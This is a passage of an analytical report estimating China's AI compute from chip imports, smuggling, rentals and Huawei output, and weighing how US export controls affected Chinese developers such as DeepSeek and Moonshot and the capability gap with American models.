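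Like ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling, the interval for the total is too wide because its low end is the sum of the four low ends and its high end is the sum of the four high ends. If the four errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 million to 4 million.

The narrower range may still be misleading, because the rented part could be far larger than Zakaria allows. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates rentals at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Adding the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China gives a total between 2.5 million and nearly 11 million. The count includes chips that have since burned out, so it is too high by an unknown amount.

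### Working backwards from the models

Nick Corvino, who wrote the companion article for ChinaTalk, estimated how many chips China would need to do the AI work it appears to do. The calculation has three steps:

- Running finished models: 237,000 H100e of constant work ÷ 0.55 = 431,000
- Training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip = 128,000
- All chips: about 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

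The 237,000 is a sum of guesses about chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses. The largest single item is business use, at 50,000. Corvino began with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one) and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino added other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much as American ones. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and industry together add 75,000, and Corvino has least confidence in that part. The 55 percent allows for chips that sit idle at night or are kept free for surges in requests.

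For training, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, assuming that Chinese laboratories under-report. The estimate then allows for several large runs a year at each of five big companies, and for smaller developers, state bodies and failed experiments. The total equals about 70 V3 runs a year. The estimate also assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, which gives 2,336 hours of use a year.

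The last step, dividing 558,000 H100e by 20 percent, matters most and has the weakest support. Corvino describes the 20 percent as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because the first two steps allowed for low use at night and for the months between training runs. Average use is about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for running models and 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

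The 20 percent could instead mean the share of chips in service. Then the other 80 percent would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Some chips surely were, but 80 percent is hard to believe given that buyers were paying smugglers well above the American price.

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare figures until they had finished, so nobody adjusted one to fit the other. The agreement between their figures is still weak evidence, because Corvino's range for the last step, 10 to 30 percent, gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, and almost any plausible supply count would have fallen between those totals.

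A reader of Corvino's ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government statement that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e running constantly, far more than either article found. The assumed rate is probably too low. Epoch AI cites tests in which one recent Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one set of software and 9,228 with another. If each of those chips counts as 2.5 H100e, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take 2.1 million H100e with the first set of software and 440,000 with the second. Neither figure is an estimate for China, because Chinese developers mostly have older chips and run different models, but the two differ so much that a token count is a poor guide to the number of chips.

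### The Chinese government's figure

China publishes its own total. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) quotes a vice minister of industry who put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1,590 exaflops in 2025, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the same figure, written as 1.59 million petaflops, and attributes it to the National Data Administration.

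Converting this to H100e requires the bit length of the operations, which neither article gives. An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, so assuming 16-bit operations gives twice as many H100e as assuming 8-bit.

| Date | Official figure (exaflops) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 91,000 | 45,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 | 398,000 |
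| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 803,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | 951,000 |

The 16-bit reading for the end of 2025 is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, which is the right comparison if the official figure covers only data centres in China. But the match is less encouraging because the official series is inconsistent. The first figure, from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), is less than half of what China had legally imported in A100s, A800s and H800s by the end of 2023. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives a ministry figure for six months later that is almost nine times as high. Either the ministry changed what it counts, or the two figures measure different things.

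The next jump, from 788 to 1,590 exaflops, is also suspicious. If the figures are for 16-bit computation, China added 810,000 H100e in six months, while Huawei's output and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling total at most 1.1 million for all of 2025. Some of the increase may be older chips that data centres installed or reported late.

Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the March 2026 figure. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares that figure with China's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers. Operators submit machines to the list voluntarily, and it ranks them by 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work, so the ratio of 6,000 is not evidence of a hidden stock of AI chips.

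### The memory that limits Huawei

Huawei is the main domestic supplier, so China's total depends heavily on how many AI chips Huawei can finish. Each chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, but Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of HBM.

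Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls on this memory took effect. Epoch AI works out how much was left at the start of 2026:

1. At 16 gigabytes a stack, and with 80 percent going to Huawei, the company had 166 million gigabytes.
2. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, allowing for the fifth of chips that fail in packaging.
3. The remaining 45 million is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

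Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, on the assumption that smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 production and saved part of the stockpile. Its estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends of all types, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, without HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
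| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts the total at 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Half of Huawei's units avoid the shortage by using slower memory. With slower memory, the 950PR is still suitable for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it is much worse at generating the answer, where memory speed limits performance.

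The row for Chinese HBM may be too optimistic. In late October, ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that only slightly more than 20 percent of the advanced HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was usable. A month later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Without the 240,000 chips in that row, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100e.

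The supply of smuggled memory is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and that a Shenzhen broker quoted a price of about $4,000. If that buys one 24-gigabyte stack, the price is about $167 a gigabyte, and the same revenue represents far less memory than Epoch AI estimated.

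### What forecasters expected in 2026

Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimates, forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, the central forecast is 800,000 H100e. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60 percent and Huawei about 25 percent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, allowed for up to a million licensed chips.

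Nvidia shipped the first licensed H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, and they brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports another $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, after which Nvidia stopped shipping. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, revenue from the two quarters corresponds to at most 110,000 chips.

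| Source of new compute | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Evidence by December 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | At most 110,000 sold |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 760,000 to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends | 120,000 | No estimate yet |

Grunewald's forecast of the total may turn out fairly accurate because its errors partly offset each other. Licensed imports were less than a quarter of the forecast amount, and Huawei's output was about four times the forecast amount. Grunewald expected the HBM shortage to limit Huawei's output. It did, but Huawei still had part of its stockpile and designed a chip that doesn't need HBM.

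Beijing was the main obstacle to H200s reaching mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since that many chips would cost about $18 billion and Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion in sales. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips, or Reuters' two sources may have overstated the stockpile.

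The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones, because China would protect demand for domestic chips regardless of US policy. China's protections have since kept out most of the American chips. IFP also estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei give a ratio of about 26.

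ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that the controls allow, for over $35 billion. If each card were equivalent to an H20, the order would add about 450,000 H100e to China's total, nearly as much as all of the country's legal imports up to the end of 2025.

### From a total to friction

Breaking down the total by route shows where additional compute is likely to come from. At the end of 2025, a Chinese H100e was most likely rented. In 2026, Beijing held back the H200s, smuggled servers became very expensive and, in November, BIS restricted rentals. By December, a company that wanted more compute was therefore increasingly likely to get it from Huawei.

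The total doesn't include what that company paid. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that the price of Huawei's 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), as memory ran short. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000, and found that a B300 at $40,000 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. At the 950DT's September price of $37,255, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.9 times as much memory speed.

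But few Chinese buyers could get a B300 for $40,000. At October's spot price of 17 million yuan a server, each B300 cost about 2.1 million yuan, including its share of the rest of the server. That is 8.5 times the price of a 950DT for 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed and twice the memory speed. Judged by price and specifications, Huawei's chip had become the better value, although Nvidia's software usually lets developers use more of a chip's peak speed.

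Countries with equal total compute can also face very different costs. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, in a few well-connected data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, mostly weak ones, with its 50,000 best chips scattered among several sites. The second country needs more electricity and more links between chips, and its chips spend more time waiting for data, so each usable hour costs more. The article argues that the second country could not train a leading model.

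The total can instead understate China's capacity to run finished models, because the H100e unit undervalues the H20 for that work. If each H20 counted as one H100 instead of 0.15, China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 H100e to 1.7 million, and the total would exceed 4 million.

We also can't tell from the total how much compute China would have bought without the controls. Chinese companies have an observed 2.8 million H100e, out of 20 million worldwide. If, hypothetically, they would have acquired 15 percent of the world total without the controls, they would have 3 million, and the controls would have reduced their compute only slightly. If they would have acquired 30 percent, they would have 6 million, and the controls would have reduced their compute by more than half. Even if we knew the size of the shortfall, we would still have to work out how much of it Washington caused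 and how much Beijing caused. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and Beijing could have lowered that price by letting the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland.

Corvino's method counts the work Chinese companies' chips already do, so it misses demand the companies didn't meet, such as requests they turned away or training runs they never started. Corvino's scenarios for 2026 suggest how large that missing demand could be. If the work of running models grew fivefold, as global token use has in a year, Chinese companies would need 11 million H100e by December under the same calculation. Huawei's output and the licensed H200s add about 1 million to the earlier 2.8 million. Developers can close some of the gap by getting more tokens from each chip, but they have to ration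 compute to deal with the rest.

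## What Chinese developers report: delay, rework and rationing

A company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei chips may spend months adapting its software. This can delay its next model and leave it with too few working chips to serve all its users in the meantime. Chip prices and compute totals don't measure these effects. Most of the evidence comes from the developers or from anonymous people close to them, and these sources often have something to gain from how they describe a shortage.

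### Waiting for the next model

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article appeared a week after BIS restricted overseas rentals.

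The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on rented chips. If each new model needs a fixed amount of compute, and training takes up the whole interval between releases, then:

new interval = old interval ÷ share of compute that remains

If Moonshot would need 12 months or more instead of 6 without its overseas compute, at least half of its compute must be abroad. If two of the six months go on work that doesn't depend on chips, the other four would have to stretch to at least ten, which puts at least 60 percent of the compute abroad. Moonshot could reduce the delay by training a smaller model or by moving chips from serving users to training.

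How far Moonshot falls behind by releasing models yearly instead of half-yearly depends on how much each model improves. If each yearly model is as good as the half-yearly schedule would have produced by that date, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its users would lose three months. But if each yearly model improves only as much as a half-yearly one used to, Moonshot would fall another six months behind its old schedule every year. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule still allows small rentals and lets data centres apply for licences.

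The delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has more than one cause. The model was due in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The same source thinks the new chip restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay in a model due that month. Attributing the whole delay to chip controls would count the effect of security teams' work at OpenAI and Anthropic as an effect of the controls. The two causes interact, because distillation saves compute and a developer who can't distil needs more chips.

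A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI heard similar complaints in 2026 while touring several leading Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and came away thinking that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI. The writer's article, *A big lesson of my China visit*, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Hosts choose what to tell their guests, but Chinese researchers have also said this in public. At a conference in Beijing, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team gave Chinese developers at most a one-in-five chance of passing the leading American companies in the next three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*.

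### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues with Huawei’s* summarises a Financial Times account of what followed. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running finished models. Industry sources told the newspaper that Chinese chips lagged in stability, chip-to-chip links and software.

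Unstable chips are a much bigger problem for training than for serving users. When a chip that serves users fails, only its own requests stop, but a failure in a training run can stop every chip in the cluster. In an invented example, if each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 5,000 chips would have a failure about every nine hours. If each failure wastes an hour, the developer loses about 10 percent of its training time. With chips that fail four times as often, it loses about 31 percent.

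The Financial Times called the delayed model R2 and reported that it had been due in May 2025. DeepSeek's next flagship was V4, released in April 2026. A separate Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Decoder, describes similar trouble with a "new flagship model", presumably V4. According to that report, DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, found the results inadequate, and made progress only after moving some of the training to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) matches the Financial Times report, so there are at most two independent accounts.

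DeepSeek released V4 eleven months after the planned release date for R2. In the cost model, with a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a delay that long is equivalent to paying about five times as much for compute. Yet in late 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost only about 1.2 times the American price. Either the server price didn't reflect most of the burden on DeepSeek, or much of the delay had nothing to do with chips.

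TechNode (2025), citing The Information, linked the R2 delay to a shortage of H20s after Washington restricted them, and reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Some of the delay caused by his dissatisfaction is friction from the controls if DeepSeek had too few chips to try enough ideas, but none of it is if a better-supplied DeepSeek would also have held back a disappointing model. Beijing is also partly responsible for the time lost on Huawei's Ascend chips, since its regulators encouraged the switch to them.

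Huawei has made progress since. It said that V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, was partly trained on its chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A Huawei-led group later used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's models, Tom's Hardware reports. Post-training adjusts a model after its main training run and usually takes much less compute. The 910C can evidently handle some training, but this is weak evidence that it could have handled the run that failed.

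### Rewriting the software, and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek had already worked around the controls once, when it trained its V3 model on H800s, whose links to other chips in the same server are less than half as fast as the H100's. Slow links are a problem for models like V3, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, spread over many chips. Each token has to go to the chips that hold the experts that process it, and the results have to come back, so slow links leave the chips idle much of the time.

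In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek describes how its engineers reduced the waiting. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the work so that a chip could process one batch of data while exchanging another. They avoided splitting individual layers of the model between chips, which would have required constant traffic, and wrote their own low-level code for moving data. That code occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 percent.

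The export controls caused only some of this effort. A developer with H100s also has to move data between chips and would have wanted most of these improvements. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that American companies constantly look for such savings too, and that scarce compute limits the experiments needed to find them. Developers can also reuse the code for their next model if they keep the same chips, but they lose much of it if they switch to Ascends.

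DeepSeek's releases show some of the preparation for that switch. V3.1, released in August 2025, used an 8-bit number format that the company said suited the next generation of Chinese chips. The Decoder points out that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, had no built-in support for this format. DeepSeek was therefore adapting a model to chips it couldn't yet buy.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which many people took as evidence that the controls had failed. As DeepSeek stated, the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This calculation also assumes that a developer can rent 2,048 H800s at an ordinary price for exactly the two months it needs them. RAND notes that DeepSeek also operated a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which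 it had bought before the controls. At about $10,000 each, those chips alone would cost $100 million, or 18 times the published figure.

The $5.6 million figure is a poor measure of friction because it omits nearly everything the controls make more expensive. A company could pay double for its servers, abandon three training runs and lose six months to rewriting code, and still publish the same number if its last run went well.

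### Rationed service

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported for Reuters. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek also warned the service would struggle to handle all requests until the second half of the year, when large Huawei systems would ship in quantity. DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply at that point, but in August it raised prices.

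| Price per million output tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, list price | $3.48 | $0.28 | 12.4 |
| Late May, after a permanent discount | $0.87 | $0.28 | 3.1 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $1.98 | $0.66 | 3.0 |
| From 16 August, peak hours | $3.96 | $1.32 | 3.0 |

*DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) describes the August change as an increase of more than four times, which DeepSeek said would "allocate resources more reasonably". But Pro's new peak price is only 14 percent above its April list price. The increase looks so large because DeepSeek had been selling Pro at a 75 percent discount. It had made that discount permanent in May (Cheng, 2026, *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts*), less than three months before the increase.

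The discount makes the April explanation harder to believe. If a shortage of high-end chips had forced DeepSeek to charge 12 times as much for Pro, cutting that price by three quarters would have drawn more users to the model it had the least capacity to run. DeepSeek may have found more capacity, or wanted customers badly enough to offer them worse service, but in either case scarcity was not the only factor in the price.

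The outages are more persuasive evidence. DeepSeek had several in 2026, including one in July that lasted about four hours. It blamed them on demand for computing power exceeding supply, and also on "insufficient system resilience", according to Xu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. A company looking for an excuse would probably have left out the second reason.

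Other Chinese companies also rationed their services. Xu reports that by August 2026, Tencent Cloud had raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu three times, and some developers had stopped selling unlimited subscriptions. But Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited how much customers could use. Rationing is therefore evidence of friction only if Chinese users face more of it than American users when demand grows equally fast.

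DeepSeek's demand grew fast. Huang (黄, 2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, cites figures from The Information that put its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, ten times as much as in all of 2025. Its spending on AI infrastructure rose from 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 to 11 billion in those seven months, about 16 times as much per month. Any developer might have had outages during such an expansion. But DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan, so lack of money probably wasn't why it was short of chips. The 11 billion yuan includes both rent and purchases, and no chip count is given, so we can't tell from it whether DeepSeek paid a premium.

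### Legal risk

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six people who made a similar claim and put the number of smuggled Blackwells at several thousand. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned chips for its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

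Liang seems to have discussed such chips himself at a meeting with investors, the minutes of which leaked in July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so the allocation comes to about 8,000 H100e, as much as about 3,200 Blackwells would provide.

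If the remark is accurate, legal risk deters the biggest companies most. They have foreign businesses and shareholders to protect, so they may accept weaker chips when a smaller rival could buy smuggled ones. The price of a smuggled server doesn't reflect this disadvantage, because the companies affected don't buy smuggled servers.

Legal risk also makes technical papers less informative. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, and it reported the chip model and the number of hours used. It did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips for V4. The American official expected the company to remove technical traces of them.

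### How far to believe the companies

A Chinese developer has reasons both to exaggerate a chip shortage and to hide one. It can use a shortage to argue for subsidies, for permission to import H200s, or for looser American rules, and to excuse an outage or a price rise. But investors may pay less for a company that can't get chips, and officials who promote Huawei don't want to hear that its chips failed.

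DeepSeek's leaked meeting is unusually good evidence because Liang was raising money at the time. Chinese media reported that he told investors about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States, neither of which would help him attract investment. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round after the remarks spread, partly because the posts frustrated Liang. Other founders may be less candid as a result. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

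In the translation by the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang says that the gap in high-quality training data is mainly a matter of time, and that neither money nor "cards" (chips) limits how fast DeepSeek can close it. His complaints about hardware are more credible because he didn't blame chips for this gap too. However, he had told the same investors a little earlier that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much of this data as American companies buy, so his remarks may be a poor guide to how much each shortage matters.

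Huawei's statement about V4-Flash deserves more caution because Huawei sells the chips. So does the news of the 910C post-training, which came from the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. American officials who want tighter controls also have an interest in showing that a successful Chinese model depended on banned chips.

DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing could produce better evidence. Huang reports that the company has chosen a bank to prepare the listing in Shanghai. The prospectus would contain audited figures for spending on chips and rentals, though it is unlikely to list smuggled servers.

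### What a repeated survey could ask

A survey that put the same questions to the same developers every six months would avoid some of these problems. It should ask about recent events and quantities, because "Are you short of compute?" invites a speech. Useful questions would include:

1. When did you last order or rent chips, how many did you ask for, how many did you get, and when did they start working?
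2. How many months of engineers' time did you spend moving software to a different type of chip?
3. What share of your chip-hours did you lose to hardware faults and abandoned runs, for each type of chip?
4. Which approved training runs did you postpone or shrink for lack of compute, and by how much?
5. What share of users' requests did you refuse or delay?
6. For each delay, how much was due to American rules, Chinese rules, a worldwide shortage, lack of money, or something else?

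The survey answers could be used directly in the cost model. Suppose a developer pays $150 million for compute that would cost an American company $100 million, a multiplier of 1.5. It also spends $10 million on rewriting software and loses 10 percent of its chip-hours, compared with 3 percent for the American company. Its multiplier is then (160 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (100 ÷ 0.97), or about 1.7. For a company a tenth of the size that needs the same $10 million of rewriting, the multiplier is about 2.7. Small developers can reduce their rewriting costs by using code that larger ones publish, so the survey should ask about that too.

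Few people would admit to using smuggled chips, but survey researchers can ask in a way that protects each respondent. Each engineer secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60 percent of 1,000 engineers say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of engineers have used smuggled chips, give or take 6 points. A survey of only 30 companies would have a margin of about 35 points, so this question has to go to individual engineers.

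The survey would also need a comparison group of American or European developers of similar size, since they too wait for chips, lose training runs and turn users away. A university or industry body that both sides trust would have to run it, because Chinese companies are unlikely to answer BIS honestly when it could use their answers to decide what to restrict next.

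## Did the controls slow Chinese AI, and at what cost

Chinese developers wait for chips, rewrite software and turn users away, yet they keep releasing strong models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. To judge whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, an analyst needs to compare how far behind Chinese models are with how far behind they would have been without the controls.

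### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a time lag. They find the first American model that did as well as a given Chinese one and count the months between the two. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and judged it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

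chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scales its ability scores so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, about 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds roughly 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about three quarters of the tasks that V4 Pro has a one-in-five chance of solving.

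DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only two months behind. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results, and two of its tests are not public. On one of these, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public mathematics test they scored 97 and 100 percent, which is too close to the maximum to show much of a gap.

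*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and which most leading Chinese developers release. It estimates that these models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can practise for public tests, and the questions can end up in their training data, so the private results are more trustworthy.

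The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks that a model has to plan and carry out alone. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI considers the simulation result weaker because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

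The measured lag can also change with the date used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Neither Kimi nor the American model it matched had changed in those 29 days. Customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, when the lag was about 52 days. That date is better for judging what a Chinese company can build.

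Epoch AI also counted back from the date of the comparison to estimate a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Their article appeared on the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model performed about as well as one Anthropic had released in June, which implies a gap of about four months at launch.

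| Chinese model | Tests | Similar American model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long cyberattacks | Opus 4.5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Mantell and Stewart, cyber | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 |
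| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 in November, 3 in December |

CAISI wrote only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, although The Decoder reported that it had found a widening gap. CAISI's next result was a smaller gap of six months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, similar to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. UK AISI also measured a shorter gap in cybersecurity than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025.

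However, the same lag in months can mean a bigger difference in ability. *On Kimi K3* puts Moonshot's earlier K3 model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. That is fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one. Epoch AI's figures fit this. On its general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, but the difference in score is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a step that took OpenAI eight months. So Chinese developers' lag in months could be shrinking while the gap in ability stays the same or even grows.

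Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

### Why the gap isn't the effect of the controls

The gap shrank as the controls tightened, which suggests that they were not the main influence on it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the peak at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and has since found gaps of about two to three and a half months. Over the same period the United States restricted the H20 and prosecuted smugglers. Losing chips is unlikely to have made Chinese developers faster, so something else must have narrowed the gap.

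New methods helped narrow the gap. DeepSeek released R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, only a month after V3 and built it on the same underlying model. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind, a little over four months. The two figures come from different indexes, so the real change may have been smaller, but DeepSeek's supply of chips can't have changed much in a month.

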